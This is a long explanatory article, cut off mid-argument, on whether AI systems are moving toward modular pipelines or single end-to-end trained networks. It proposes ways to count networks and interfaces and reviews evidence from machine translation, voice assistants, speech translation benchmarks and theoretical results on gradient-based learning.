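# Will AI systems become more modular or more end-to-end? Evidence from chatbots, architecture search and robots, and forecasts to 2030

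## What do "modular" and "end-to-end" mean, and how are modules counted?

Builders assemble a modular AI system from separate parts, each with its own job, and decide what passes from one part to the next. In an end-to-end system, a single training process adjusts everything between the raw input and the final output together to improve the final result. A voice assistant can take either form. Its builders can connect a speech recogniser, which turns sound into text, to a language model that writes a reply and a synthesiser that reads the reply aloud, or they can train one network that takes in sound and puts out sound. Most working systems fall somewhere between the two.

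Researchers disagree about which way the best systems are moving. *The shift from models to compound AI systems* (Zaharia, Khattab and colleagues, 2024) said that state-of-the-art results increasingly came from systems with several components. *Beyond Pipelines* (Sang, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) reported the opposite for agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks by taking actions, such as searching the web or clicking through a program. It said that planning, memory and tool use were moving out of hand-written code and into a single trained model. *Design Methodology and Performance Trade-offs Management for Distributed and Compound AI Systems* (Gravara, Stanisic and Nastic, 2026) called for a move from single models to composed systems. All three are mainly about systems built around a large language model, the kind of text-generating network behind chatbots. Much of the disagreement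 comes from what each treats as a part, so the counting rules have to come before the evidence.

### How a network learns, and where the learning stops

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, arranged in layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, multiplies and adds them using its weights, applies a simple nonlinear function to the results, and passes the new list to the next layer. Without the nonlinear functions, the whole network would be equivalent to a single layer of weighted sums. At the start of training, the weights are random and the output is useless.

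Training needs a loss, a number that is high when the output is bad and low when it is good. For a speech recogniser, the loss might be high when the network gave a low probability to the word the speaker said. A training program runs a small batch of examples and calculates a slope for each weight, which is how fast the loss changes as that weight increases. The list of slopes is the gradient. The program then moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. Repeating this process over many batches is gradient descent.

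The slopes come from the chain rule of calculus. Suppose one part of a system, with weights *a*, turns the input *x* into *z*, and another part, with weights *b*, turns *z* into the output *y*:

z = f(x; a), y = g(z; b)

Then the effect of *a* on the loss *L* is a product:

∂L/∂a = ∂L/∂y · ∂y/∂z · ∂z/∂a

Every factor in that product has to exist, and if any factor is zero, the whole product is zero. When *z* is a list of numbers that changes smoothly with *a*, training can improve *f* using only a measure of how good *y* is.

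Now suppose *z* is text. If the recogniser gives a probability of 0.52 to "fifteen" and 0.48 to "fifty", the program writes "fifteen". If a small change to a weight shifts the probabilities to 0.51 and 0.49, the text stays the same, so the slope is zero. A larger change can switch the text to "fifty", but the slope doesn't exist at the point where it switches. Gradient training therefore cannot use a mistake in the assistant's final reply to correct the recogniser that caused it. A calculator, a database or a web search blocks gradients in much the same way.

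*Compound AI Systems Optimization* (Lee, Yi and colleagues, 2025) surveys 26 methods for tuning systems whose joins gradients cannot cross. One of them, DSPy, collects examples from runs that scored well and puts them into the prompts. Another, TextGrad, has an extra language model criticize each part, then uses the criticism to rewrite that part's prompt. Others use reinforcement learning, which scores whole runs by their results and makes the choices in the good runs more likely, without needing a gradient through the join. Joint training across a text join is therefore possible, though harder and less precise.

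### From pipelines to single networks

The traditional arrangement is a pipeline, a modular system whose parts run in a fixed order, each using the output of the one before. *Modularity in Deep Learning* (Sun and Guyon, 2023) gives the example of older software for reading text in images, which cut a word into characters and then recognised the characters. Language processing pipelines had more steps. They split text into sentences and sentences into words, then labelled the parts of speech and worked out the grammar. When the final result was wrong, an engineer could look for the stage at fault and fix only that stage.

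Each stage can be a neural network without changing the overall design. The voice assistant's three networks each have their own training data and loss function, and they pass text from one to the next. OpenAI's current developer guide, *Voice agents*, still offers this arrangement to people who want to inspect or alter the text between stages, or to replace one component without changing the others.

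Joint training goes a step further, in that the networks keep their separate jobs but learn from a shared objective, so each adapts to the others. In 2022 the computer scientist Yann LeCun proposed an architecture that would allow this. *Modularity is the Bedrock of Natural and Artificial Intelligence* (Salatiello, 2026) describes its six parts, which include a perception module, a world model that predicts what will happen next, and an actor that picks actions. All six are differentiable, meaning that their slopes can be calculated, so gradients can pass through every connection between them. The system is clearly modular on a diagram, but it would behave like one large network if trained as a whole.

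The next step beyond joint training is a single network, which may still have specialised regions inside it. A single model can also call tools. Sang and colleagues cite OpenAI's o3, which learned in training when and how to call on a range of tools as part of its reasoning. Such a model writes a request in a format that designers specified, ordinary software runs the search or program, and the result comes back as more input. Its training puts it near the end-to-end extreme, but its list of parts looks more like a pipeline's. A single scale from "modular" to "end-to-end" therefore doesn't work very well, and it helps to keep two numbers.

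### The network count and the interface count

The network count is the number of separately trained networks that run when people use a system. Networks that were last trained together on one objective count as one, and copies of the same network count once. A network counts even if only some requests use it, but not if it runs only during training. For example, a generative adversarial network trains an image generator against a second network that tries to tell its images from real ones. Only the generator counts, because the second network isn't needed to produce images after training.

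The interface count is the number of points in a running system where designers, not training, fixed what passes from one part to the next. Text, a yes-or-no signal and a tool's request format all qualify. A list of numbers whose meaning emerged in training does not, even though someone chose its length. The user's input and the final output don't count because they are the system's outer edge. A request and its reply over the same connection count once. An outside service such as a web search engine adds an interface, but nothing inside the service counts, because any networks the search company runs belong to another system.

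The rules give these numbers for eight arrangements:

| System | Network count | Interface count |
|---|---|---|
| Speech recogniser, language model and synthesiser in a chain | 3 | 2 |
| Speech-to-speech model | 1 | 0 |
| Mixture-of-experts language model | 1 | 0 |
| Twenty copies of one model, one of them leading the rest | 1 | 19 |
| One model with a search engine and a code interpreter | 1 | 2 |
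| A trained router that picks a small or a large model | 3 | 2 |
| Language model and image generator, tuned together, with text between them | 1 | 1 |
| Frozen vision model feeding a frozen language model through learned layers | 2 | 0 |

Modules are easy to count in ChatGPT's voice mode. OpenAI's *Hello GPT‑4o* (2024) describes the first version as three separate models, with text passing from the transcriber to the language model and then to the synthesiser, which makes three modules and two hand-offs. For GPT‑4o, OpenAI trained one network across text, vision and audio, which makes one module and no hand-offs.

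Modules are harder to count in products than in models, though. Uberti and Malkani (2026), in *How we built a realtime system for responsive voice AI*, mention that OpenAI's earlier voice systems also used a turn detector, a tiny model that guessed when the user had finished speaking so that the large model could start. Strictly, the single-model voice mode therefore counts as 2 and 1. However, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026) attributes the detection to silence. If a plain loudness threshold did the detection, the count would be 1 and 1, and a forecaster would have to settle such cases in advance. GPT‑Live, the voice system that OpenAI launched in July 2026, has no turn detector in the audio path but hands harder questions to a second, larger model, so it also counts as 2 and 1 before any tools. Its servers also split the continuous speech into separate messages for the on-screen transcript,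 but this doesn't change the counts because it is not on the path from the user's voice to the spoken reply.

The mixture-of-experts model is where the vocabulary misleads people most. It is a network in which some layers contain many parallel blocks, the "experts", and a small gating network that decides which blocks process each piece of input. The layer's output is a weighted sum,

y = Σ αⱼ · mⱼ(x),

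where mⱼ(x) is the output of expert *j*, αⱼ is the weight that the gate assigns to it, and the sum runs over the experts that the gate selected. Sun and Guyon give the Switch Transformer as the extreme example, with 1.6 trillion weights. Salatiello adds that it sends each token (a word or piece of a word) to one expert only, which made training seven times faster. All this sounds like a committee of models with a router in front. But the experts and the gate learn together, from one loss. Nobody assigns an expert its subject, and what passes in and out of it is a list of numbers that training gave its meaning. The count is 1 and 0, the same as for a network with no experts at all.

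Salatiello notes that gradient descent cannot train an all-or-nothing choice end to end, such as choosing one expert and dropping the others. *Modular Deep Learning* (Pfeiffer, Ruder and colleagues, 2023) classes mixture-of-experts as soft selection because the gate produces smoothly varying weights, though recent versions keep only the top few experts or the top one. The gradient reaches the gate through the weights αⱼ of the experts it kept, so the gate gets no signal about the ones it dropped. This helps to explain a common failure in which a few experts receive nearly all the input, and hence nearly all the training, while the rest go unused.

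A router, in the ordinary sense, is a component that decides which of several models answers a request. Gravara and colleagues list it among eight common patterns for composing systems. If the router is a trained network choosing between two separately trained models, the system has three networks and two interfaces, although each request runs only two of the networks. For two other patterns on their list, the count depends on how the component is built. A guardrail, which filters unsafe inputs or outputs, adds a network if it is a trained classifier, but only an interface if it is a list of forbidden words. A sampler, which draws several answers from one model and keeps the best, adds a network only if the judge that picks the best answer is a network.

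Twenty copies of one model working as a team count as one network, because they share the same weights and differ only in their instructions. The number of interfaces depends on how the designers connect the copies. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* describes a pattern in which one run of a model splits up a task, delegates the pieces to other runs and combines their results. With one leader and nineteen workers, this pattern has 19 interfaces. If all twenty copies answer the same question and a program counts the votes, there are 20. If every copy can write to every other, there are 20 × 19 / 2 = 190. The copies count as one network only while their weights stay identical. Lee and colleagues describe a method, SiriuS, that gives copies roles such as physicist and mathematician, then trains each one separately on transcripts of its own successful work. Twenty copies trained this way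 would count as twenty networks.

In the last two rows of the table, the designed interfaces don't match the boundaries between networks. Lee and colleagues describe a method for tuning a language model and an image generator on a shared objective. Under the training rule, the two count as one network, but the text passed between them is still a designed interface. Pfeiffer and colleagues discuss Flamingo, a model for images and text. Its developers froze the weights of a finished vision model and a finished language model, then trained new layers that carry information from images into the language model. If the new layers count as part of the language model, Flamingo has two networks with no designed interface between them.

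The voice chain has 3 networks and 2 interfaces, while the team of twenty has 1 network and 19 interfaces. Both counts are accurate, but they support different descriptions of a move from the voice chain to the team. Someone who counts networks will describe it as consolidation, while someone who counts interfaces will describe it as the spread of modular design.

Published definitions differ, roughly, in whether they count tools as parts of the system. Sang and colleagues write a pipeline agent as *a* = f_pipeline(π_θ), where π_θ is the model's policy, its rule for choosing what to do given its weights θ, and f_pipeline is a hand-written procedure that wraps around the policy and determines the final action *a*. For what they call a model-native agent, they write π_agent ≡ π_θ, meaning that the agent's policy is the model's policy. Neither formula has a term for tools. Lee and colleagues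 write a compound system as Φ = (*G*, *F*), where *G* is a graph whose nodes each carry out an operation from the set *F*. A call to an outside tool is a node, just as a call to a language model is. OpenAI's Deep Research, an agent that the company made by further training o3 and that searches the web as it works, is therefore a single model under Sang and colleagues' definition and a compound system under Lee and colleagues', even though no fact about the agent is in dispute.

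### Modularity inside a network

Much of the academic literature on "modular deep learning" uses "modular" in another sense, to describe divisions within one network or small additions to it. Pfeiffer and colleagues sort such methods by what the added part computes, how the network chooses which parts to use, how it combines their outputs, and how the parts are trained. A typical example is the adapter, a small set of new layers inserted into a trained model to suit it to another language or task. Here, an adapter counts as part of the network it sits in.

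Sun and Guyon define modularity even more broadly. They find no agreed definition, so they settle for the property of being divisible into sub-entities, which they apply to datasets and tasks as well as models. A single layer then counts as a module, and so does a whole network. This definition may be right for a survey, but it is no use for tracking a trend because it makes every neural network modular.

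Salatiello distinguishes modularity that is implicit in any layered network, modularity that emerges in training (such as small circuits that help a language model learn from examples in its prompt), and modularity that designers build in. The built-in group includes the experts of a mixture-of-experts model, the databases of company chatbots and the agents of multi-agent systems. Asking where AI systems are heading requires separating the experts from the other two, because training determines what an expert's inputs mean, whereas designers choose what kind of message an agent receives.

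Divisions inside a network are also hard to identify. Sun and Guyon report an experiment by Béna and Goodman, who built a network from two parallel modules, varied the number of connections between them, and had it judge whether two digits had the same parity (both odd or both even). The modules took on distinct jobs only when the connections were extremely sparse. With even a moderate number, their functions became entangled. In work that Salatiello cites, Csordás and colleagues isolated sub-networks responsible for particular subtasks, but the network didn't reuse them when the same rule came up in a new combination. The number of modules found inside a network would therefore depend heavily on the search method, and neither count includes internal specialisation.

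### Who fixes the order of the steps

Under either count, systems also differ in how their sequence of steps is decided. Anthropic separates workflows, in which designers write the sequence of steps in code, from agents, in which the model's output determines what happens next. Yue, Bhandari and colleagues (2026) make a finer version of this distinction in *From Static Templates to Dynamic Runtime Graphs*. They call a workflow static if its makers fix the structure before deployment, and dynamic if the system selects, generates or revises the structure for a particular run.

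They also separate the reusable template from the realized graph, which is the structure that one run actually used. An agent team's template may contain a single facility for starting sub-agents (separate runs of a model that each get part of a task), while the realized graph of a busy run contains nineteen joins. Interfaces are counted in the realized graph, so the count is best given as a range when the model decides how many sub-agents to start.

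Neither count changes if the only change to a system is who or what sets the order of steps. *Learning to Construct Practical Agentic Systems* (2026) compares hand-built static workflows with a dynamic one that has the same tools and underlying model. It finds that the static workflows are usually more accurate and, on average, cost less than half as much. Most people would call the static version more modular, even though its networks and tools are the same. So it is worth recording who or what sets the order of steps alongside the two counts.

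### What "state of the art" covers

"State of the art" here means the documented system of its kind with the best results on the task in a given year. In Gravara and colleagues' case studies, composed systems came within 2.5 to 4 percentage points of the single models' accuracy while cutting delay by up to 60% and cost by up to 71%. Those savings are a good reason to build composed systems, but they are little evidence of what the most capable systems look like. Availability is also a poor guide, since OpenAI currently offers developers the three-stage voice chain, the single speech model and GPT‑Live.

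Requiring documentation leaves out some strong systems, because companies don't always publish what their products consist of. Salatiello can report only rumours that certain leading language models use mixture-of-experts layers. Those layers wouldn't affect the count, which is 1 and 0 with or without them. An undisclosed router or safety classifier would change it, so a count from public documents is best read as a minimum.

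## Why would one trained network outperform a chain of separate parts?

Machine translation is the best-documented case of one trained network replacing a system of separate parts. When Google Translate launched in 2006, it used phrase-based translation, which splits a sentence into words and phrases, translates them largely independently and assembles the results. *Moving to Neural Machine Translation at Google* (Schuster, 2017) described that system as "lots of individual pieces" that Google had "optimized somewhat independently". *A Neural Network for Machine Translation, at Production Scale* (Le and Schuster, 2016) announced its replacement, a neural network that takes in the whole sentence and produces the translation one word at a time. Google started with Chinese to English, which accounted for about 18 million translations a day, and had moved 97 languages to the new system by August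 2017.

To measure the improvement, Wu, Schuster and colleagues (2016), in *Google's Neural Machine Translation System*, asked people fluent in both languages to score translations from 0 (nonsense) to 6 (perfect). From English to Spanish, the old system averaged 4.885, the new one 5.428 and human translators 5.504. Google called this an 87% reduction in errors, but it is really the share of the gap to human translators that the new system closed:

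(5.428 − 4.885) / (5.504 − 4.885) ≈ 0.877

Across the six translation directions that Google tested, the figure ranged from 58% to 87%. In a separate evaluation, *Fine-grained human evaluation of neural versus phrase-based machine translation* (2017), annotators marked individual mistakes and found 54% fewer in a neural system's output than in a phrase-based system's.

It is harder to say how much of this came from end-to-end training, because Google also switched from statistical methods to neural networks at the same time and ran the result on new chips. Wu and colleagues compared the network with the old system and with people, but not with a chain of neural networks of similar size. They also note that earlier neural translators had been less accurate than phrase-based ones when both had very large datasets to learn from, so replacing the chain with a single network wasn't enough by itself.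 Still, there are four general reasons to expect a single network to do better, and each plausibly contributed here.

### Information that a stage drops is gone

A phrase-based translator that handles each phrase separately can't use a clue from the other end of the sentence. Similarly, a voice assistant that works from a transcript usually misses the speaker's tone of voice, because the transcript leaves it out.

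The data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, makes the point exact. Let *A* be the audio, *T* the transcript, and *Y* whatever the system has to work out. The mutual information I(A; Y) is the amount by which knowing *A* reduces uncertainty about *Y*, in bits. If the transcriber produces *T* from *A* alone, then

I(T; Y) ≤ I(A; Y),

and nothing that later stages compute from *T* alone can hold more information about *Y* than *T* does. Suppose that callers who say "oh, great" are sincere half the time and sarcastic half the time, and that their tone always gives them away. The audio then carries one bit about what they mean and the transcript carries none. A language model that gets only the transcript will be right half the time, however large it is.

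The two sides of the inequality can also be equal. In *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis*, Billa (2026) calls the difference the acoustic surplus and expects it to be close to zero for tasks such as identifying the topic of a news story. On those tasks, the argument from lost information gives no reason to prefer a single model.

*Almost Human, Except When It Matters* (Mangla, 2026) tests cases where the sound of a call carries important information that the words leave out. In nearly all of its 183 phone-call scenarios, the caller's words stay fixed while a change in the sound changes the right action. In one, a customer agrees to a disconnection date while a medical monitor beeps in the background. The utility's rules then require a hold, but someone reading only the words would schedule the disconnection. The transcriber in Mangla's words-only pipeline dropped 11 of 13 background sounds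 and 35 of 36 second voices, so the rest of the pipeline rarely received these cues. On calls where the sound required a protective step, the pipeline carried out the routine request 58% of the time.

Systems that take in the audio directly did better, but by less than the theorem allows. The 28 that Mangla tested carried out the routine request 41% of the time. Mangla also ran 23 of them on the exact transcript, and audio improved the actions of only 11 by more than it improved the pipeline's. In the medical monitor case, all four leading systems identified the beeping when asked about it, but three scheduled the disconnection anyway and none applied the hold.

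*Heard but Not Heeded* (Koduru, Singh and colleagues, 2026) traced where such models lose information about tone. Using recordings of the same sentences in seven speaking styles, the researchers trained simple classifiers to guess the style from the numbers inside each network. In the later layers of the part that processes audio, the classifiers were right 82–85% of the time. When asked to describe the tone in words, three of the models were right 20%, 23% and 54% of the time, compared with 14% for random guessing. So the inequality limits what a pipeline can do, but it doesn't imply that a single network will use the extra information it receives.

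A pipeline's designers can also pass along more than the words. *Minimizing Modality Gap from the Input Side* (2026) describes a system that sends a language model the transcript along with a learned list of numbers that carries tone. Without those numbers, its accuracy on an audio benchmark fell from 64.8% to 38.1%. In Mangla's test, a text-only model given a written description of the caller's voice scored 0.76, while no unaided audio system scored above 0.57. The 0.76 is an upper bound for a pipeline, because the descriptions came from the instructions used to synthesise the voices, not from software listening to the call. Still, the result suggests that passing only a transcript is a bigger problem for a pipeline than being split into parts. The remaining argument for a single network is that a pipeline's designers have to know in advance what to add, and a designer who remembers to pass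 on the caller's mood may not think of the medical monitor.

### Errors add up along a chain

If six stages each give the right output 95% of the time and their errors are independent, all six are right about 74% of the time (0.95⁶). An error rate that seems tolerable in each stage therefore makes the whole chain fail on about a quarter of inputs.

The chain's actual success rate depends on how the errors overlap. If no two stages fail on the same input, the failure rates add up, and the chain succeeds 70% of the time. If all six fail on the same inputs, such as recordings from a bad microphone, it succeeds 95% of the time. The usual calculation is therefore close to the worst case. Later stages can also repair earlier mistakes, as when a language model receives "the whether is nice" and treats it as a remark about the weather. If later stages repair half of the errors from the first five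 stages, the chain succeeds about 84% of the time.

*NaijaS2ST* (2026), which covers speech translation for Nigerian languages, reports a pattern consistent with transcription errors compounding in the translation stage. In *Benchmarking Speech-to-Speech Translation Models* (2026), a chain of transcriber, translator and synthesiser scored 0.646 for the quality of its translated text on one set of recordings, while a single model, Qwen3-Omni, scored 0.838. But when the benchmark scored a transcript of the spoken output instead, a two-stage chain came first with 0.804. The two chains used different component models, so the extra stage may not be why the longer one did worse.

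The broadest comparison favours pipelines slightly. In *Hearing to Translate*, Papi, Garcia Gilabert and colleagues (2025) tested 22 systems that translate speech in one language into text in another, all with fewer than 32 billion weights. They found pipelines the most reliable overall, although the newest single models matched or beat them in some cases. On one standard test of translation from English, the single models Voxtral and Qwen3-Omni scored 94.7 and 94.4, against 93.6 for the best pipelines. *MLLP-VRAIN UPV system for the IWSLT 2026 Simultaneous Speech Translation task* (2026) describes a pipeline entered in that year's contest, chosen partly because pipelines had performed best the year before. When both stages of a pipeline are strong, few errors compound from one to the next, so a single network has less room to improve on it.

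Billa's experiments help to explain why. When Billa replaced a large transcriber with one about a sixth of its size and kept the same language model, accuracy on three text classification tasks fell by at most 0.7 percentage points. Most of the extra transcription errors evidently didn't affect the answer. Billa also compared Ultravox, a single speech model, with a chain made of a transcriber and the same language model that Ultravox contains. When both systems got a news topic wrong, they chose the same wrong topic 96% of the time, and 81% of those shared errors followed a correct transcription. In another task, both systems turned "mountie" into "Amante", lost the clue that the question was about Canada, and gave the same wrong answer. A single network can still work in steps internally, and an early mistake can spoil the later steps.

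Billa found that background noise hurt the better pipeline less than the single models, even though a pipeline's transcriber has to commit to a word before the language model can help. With other voices as loud as the speaker, the pipeline lost 0.5 to 4.2 points on the text tasks, while the single models lost 3.9 to 12.7 points on two of them. Billa attributes this to the transcriber, Whisper, which was trained on 680,000 hours of varied audio. Some of the single models, such as Gemini 2.0 Flash, are now old, so the gap may have closed. But the result shows that a chain can cope with noise better than a single network when one of its parts is much better trained for the hard step.

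### Each part may learn the wrong thing

A first stage can do its own task without error and still pass on the wrong information. Suppose the input is two independent numbers with mean zero, *x*₁ with variance 9 and *x*₂ with variance 1. The system has to output *x*₂, but the first stage can pass on only one number, a weighted sum of *x*₁ and *x*₂.

If designers train the first stage separately to preserve its input, its loss is the squared error in reconstructing both numbers. Sending *x*₁ loses *x*₂, for an error of 1, while sending *x*₂ loses *x*₁, for an error of 9, so the first stage learns to send *x*₁. But *x*₁ is unrelated to the target, so the second stage can do no better than always predict zero, for an average squared error of 1. Joint training scores the first stage by the final output, so that stage learns to send *x*₂ and the error falls to 0.

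| What the first stage sends | Error in reconstructing the input | Error in the final output |
|---|---|---|
| *x*₁ | 1 | 1 |
| Equal mix of *x*₁ and *x*₂ | 1.8 | 0.9 |
| *x*₂ | 9 | 0 |

The two columns show that the whole system's error rises as the first stage's error falls. More training data for either stage would not fix this. A designer who knew that only *x*₂ mattered could change the first stage's objective, but in real systems the useful detail is often something like a pause or a rising pitch, and nobody has listed all such details in advance.

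However, joint training helps only to the extent that the final objective is the right one. Wu and colleagues at Google first trained a translation network to predict human translations, then trained it further to raise its BLEU score, an automatic measure of how closely the wording matches a reference translation. For English to French, the BLEU score rose from 40.35 to 41.16, while the average human rating went from 4.46 to 4.44. The human test used only 500 sentences and could have missed a small gain, but Google left this extra training out of the models it tested on its own production data.

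The audio models in Koduru and colleagues' study may be another case. Qwen2-Audio, which was trained to produce text, correctly identified 1.2% of whispers, while Qwen2.5-Omni, which was trained to produce speech as well, identified 93.9%. Koduru and colleagues credit the training objective, since producing speech requires information about how it sounds. The objective probably made some difference, but the two models also differ in other parts of their design, and a third model, Chroma, identified only 15% of whispers even though it also produces speech.

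### One general model can serve many tasks

The remaining argument is about cost. Training a separate network for every task makes sense when training is cheap, but it is wasteful when good performance takes an enormous training run and most of what the network learns would be useful for other tasks. Developers train a foundation model on broad data and then adapt it to particular uses, so those uses share the cost of the initial training.

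Say a specialised model costs *C* to train, while a general model costs *G* once and then *a* for each task it has to adapt to. For *n* tasks, the general model is cheaper when

G + na < nC, or n > G / (C − a).

With *C* at $10 million, *G* at $900 million and *a* at $1 million, the break-even point is 100 tasks. For 1,000 tasks, the specialised models would cost $10 billion and the general one $1.9 billion.

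A network trained on several tasks can also learn skills for which it has little or no direct data. Schuster reports that Google trained one network to translate between English and both Spanish and Portuguese, in both directions, with a marker in front of each sentence to indicate the target language. It translated almost as well as four separate networks, scoring 0.4 and 0.7 BLEU points higher out of English and 0.8 points lower in each direction into English. It could also translate from Portuguese to Spanish, with a score of 24.0, although its training data did not include that pair.

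Papi and colleagues say that general language models have matched or surpassed specialised translators in recent translation contests. The comparison isn't always even. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025) used the same generic instruction for every language model and warned that this could handicap those tuned to particular translation prompts. But ordinary users also tend to write generic instructions, so this may be a fair test of the translations they would get.

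The cost argument is incomplete because training isn't the only expense. A large general model usually costs more to run than a small specialised one. If the difference is a tenth of a cent per request, ten billion requests cost an extra $10 million, as much as training the specialised model in the example above. In 2020, OpenAI released GPT-3, a language model that could attempt many tasks from a written instruction, which made it possible to test whether a general model is cheaper overall. One could take a representative set of language tasks, add up the cost of building and running specialised systems that did them equally well, and compare the total with the cost of GPT-3. The comparison would also have to put a value on convenience, since a user can describe a new task to a general model in a sentence, while a specialised system for it may not exist.

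For heavily used, fairly narrow tasks such as translation, it may be cheapest to train a general model and then shrink it into a specialised one. This saves on both training and running costs, but each specialised version has its own weights and so adds a network to any system that uses it. A single general model can also fill several positions in a chain, for instance by planning a task, carrying it out and checking the result. This reduces the number of networks but not the number of interfaces. The savings from shared learning are therefore a good reason to expect fewer large training runs, but a much weaker reason to expect systems without designed interfaces.

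### "The Bitter Lesson" and modular design

People who expect single networks to win often cite *The Bitter Lesson*, a short essay by the computer scientist Richard Sutton (2019). Sutton argues that across 70 years of AI research, general methods that use growing computing power have beaten methods that rely on human knowledge of the problem. He says that building in knowledge helps at first and satisfies the researcher, but progress then levels off, and the breakthrough eventually comes from scaling up search or learning. His examples are chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. He adds that the two approaches need not conflict in principle, but researchers who spend time on one have less time for the other.

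Sutton's essay argues against building human knowledge into AI systems, and never mentions modules, pipelines or end-to-end training. The methods it recommends include search, which in chess meant examining huge numbers of positions on special hardware, with little learning. A chain of learned parts that all improve with more computing power is compatible with everything Sutton says. His argument counts against a modular system when the division into parts depends on a human theory of the task that extra computing power can't correct. The phrase-based translator is a fairly good example of such a system, but a language model that calls a search engine is a poor one, because the search engine supplies facts and doesn't determine how the model reasons.

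The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied a week later, in *A Better Lesson*, that human knowledge had moved into the design of the networks and their training data. Convolutional networks, then the standard for labelling images, worked well because people had designed them to recognise an object wherever it appears in the picture. People also chose the training data and labels, and Brooks wanted all of that work counted as part of what a solution requires. Google's translation network supports his argument. Its engineers chose the number of layers and the method for cutting words into pieces, and they hand-tuned two settings outside the network to discourage translations that were too short or left words out. On one English-to-French test, those two settings raised the BLEU score from 30.3 to 31.4, a bigger gain than the network got from training on BLEU directly.

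## What keeps AI systems divided into parts?

Suppose a task has four steps with ten options each, and only one combination works. A learner that gets feedback only on the final result may have to try all 10 × 10 × 10 × 10 = 10,000 combinations. If it gets feedback after each step, it needs to try at most 40 options. With ten steps, the maximums rise to 10 billion and 100.

This is the simplest argument for dividing an AI system into parts and training each part on its own job. But neural networks trained by gradient descent don't search blindly. They can often learn something from a result that is only partly right, so the argument depends on how often the final result gives them too little to learn from.

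### When the final result teaches too little

Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017), in *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, built a task of this kind. Each input was a set of small pictures, each showing a line that sloped up or down, and the system had to determine whether the number of downward lines was odd or even. One network scored each picture, and another combined the scores. When the researchers also trained the scoring network on the slope in each picture, the system learned quickly. When they trained the system on the final answer alone, it succeeded with one or two pictures but failed completely with three, even with eight times as many training steps.

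Suppose, for example, that early in training the scoring network gets each slope right 55% of the time, with independent errors. The combined answer is right 55% of the time for one picture, 50.5% for two and 50.05% for three. In general, if the network is right about each picture with probability (1 + r)/2, the combined answer for *k* pictures is right with probability (1 + rᵏ)/2. Here r is 0.1, so each extra picture makes the advantage over guessing ten times smaller, and random variation between training batches soon hides it.

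Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also proved a limit for an idealised version, in which each picture is a list of *d* random numbers and an unknown linear rule decides its label. The amount by which the gradient depends on the correct rule is at most

G² · O(√(k log d / d))ᵏ,

where *G* measures how strongly the network's output responds to its weights. The limit applies to any network design, so a bigger network is no way round it. But it describes weights that someone chose without knowing the rule, such as the random weights at the start of training.

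*Limits of End-to-End Learning* (Glasmachers, 2017) reports a similar failure on an even simpler task. Each module had 94 weights and learned to copy one of ten symbols from its input to its output through a narrow middle layer. One module learned easily, but each module added to the chain made joint training take roughly ten times as long. With five modules, eight of ten runs had still not succeeded after a billion gradient calculations. In another experiment, a simulated robot planned five moves using one module that predicted the effects of moves and another that chose them. Each module learned easily on its own, but when Glasmachers trained them together, only 47 of 100 runs worked. In the other 53, the robot learned to turn on the spot, which avoided penalties but never reached the goal.

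Glasmachers calls these examples somewhat contrived and says the paper hasn't proven its main claim, that end-to-end training alone won't be enough for future systems. The copying modules also used an S-shaped function whose slope is never more than a quarter, so a long chain of them can shrink the gradient quickly. Modern networks mostly use other functions, along with shortcuts that let signals skip layers, so the tenfold penalty is probably much too high for them. The robot's problem is more general, because neither part could improve until the other was good.

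### What pretraining changes

A large pretrained model differs from the systems in both studies because it starts with useful skills. In the four-step task, random guessing succeeds once in 10,000 attempts. A model that already gets each step right 70% of the time succeeds in 24% of attempts, so training on final results has plenty of good runs to reinforce. But over 50 steps at the same accuracy, it would succeed only about once in 56 million attempts. Pretraining just one part isn't enough either. When Glasmachers put four untrained copying modules on top of a digit recogniser that already had well-tuned filters, the system still didn't learn.

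Easy examples can help a model get started. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) studies a one-layer transformer, a very small version of the kind of network used in language models, that is trained to find the end of a chain of linked points and rewarded only for its final answer. The paper proves that the transformer learns to follow the chain link by link if enough of the training examples start near the end. Without such examples, learning becomes infeasible as the chains get longer. The starting model matters too. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that training models to judge whole solutions also made them better at judging individual steps. In one model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the ability to judge steps later declined, apparently because the model had learned a shortcut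 for predicting whether the final answer was wrong.

Developers can also give a single network feedback on every step. Wies, Levine and Shashua (2022), in *Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks*, proved that a simple network can learn a harder odd-or-even task, in which it doesn't know which half of the input matters, if its training examples include the answers to sub-problems. The network writes out those answers before giving the final one. They also cite an experiment on adding eight-digit numbers, in which writing out the steps raised accuracy from about 35% to more than 99%. A system trained this way is still one network with no designed interfaces.

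The number of examples needed to learn a task is separate from the amount of computation needed. *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning* (Hanneke, Mehalel and Moran, 2026) studies rules that a model applies repeatedly and that are simple enough to learn one step at a time. If the examples show every step, the number of examples needed doesn't grow with the number of steps. If they show only the final answer, it can stay constant, grow in proportion to the number of steps, or grow at almost any rate in between. *A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought* (2025) describes a case where the final answer is easier to learn than a single step, because every candidate rule leads to the same answer after two steps.

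So the gap in examples is at most proportional to the number of steps, which is far smaller than the gap between 40 and 10,000. One example can rule out many combinations, but finding the one that remains is hard. *Learning to Reason with Curriculum II* (2026) notes that learning from final answers can be computationally hard even when learning each step is easy. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) reaches a compatible result for reinforcement learning. If the data covers the situations a good policy would meet, scoring only whole runs requires more data than scoring each step, by a factor that grows only polynomially with the number of steps. These results are a good reason to show a model the steps, but only a weak reason to use a separate network for each one.

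Pretraining does not, however, reduce the amount of testing a system needs. *On the Sample Complexity of End-to-end Training vs. Semantic Abstraction Training* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2016), by two researchers at the driver-assistance company Mobileye, considers systems that must almost never fail. Suppose the highest acceptable failure rate is ε. A system that fails twice as often has its first failure after 1/(2ε) inputs on average, so a much shorter test can't distinguish it from an acceptable system. If ε is one in a billion, the test needs about 500 million inputs.

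They argue that a modular system can get by with far fewer. A car hits a vehicle that it failed to detect only if the vehicle is in a dangerous position and the detector misses it. If the detector misses vehicles in dangerous positions no more often than other vehicles, then

P(danger and miss) ≤ P(danger) × P(miss),

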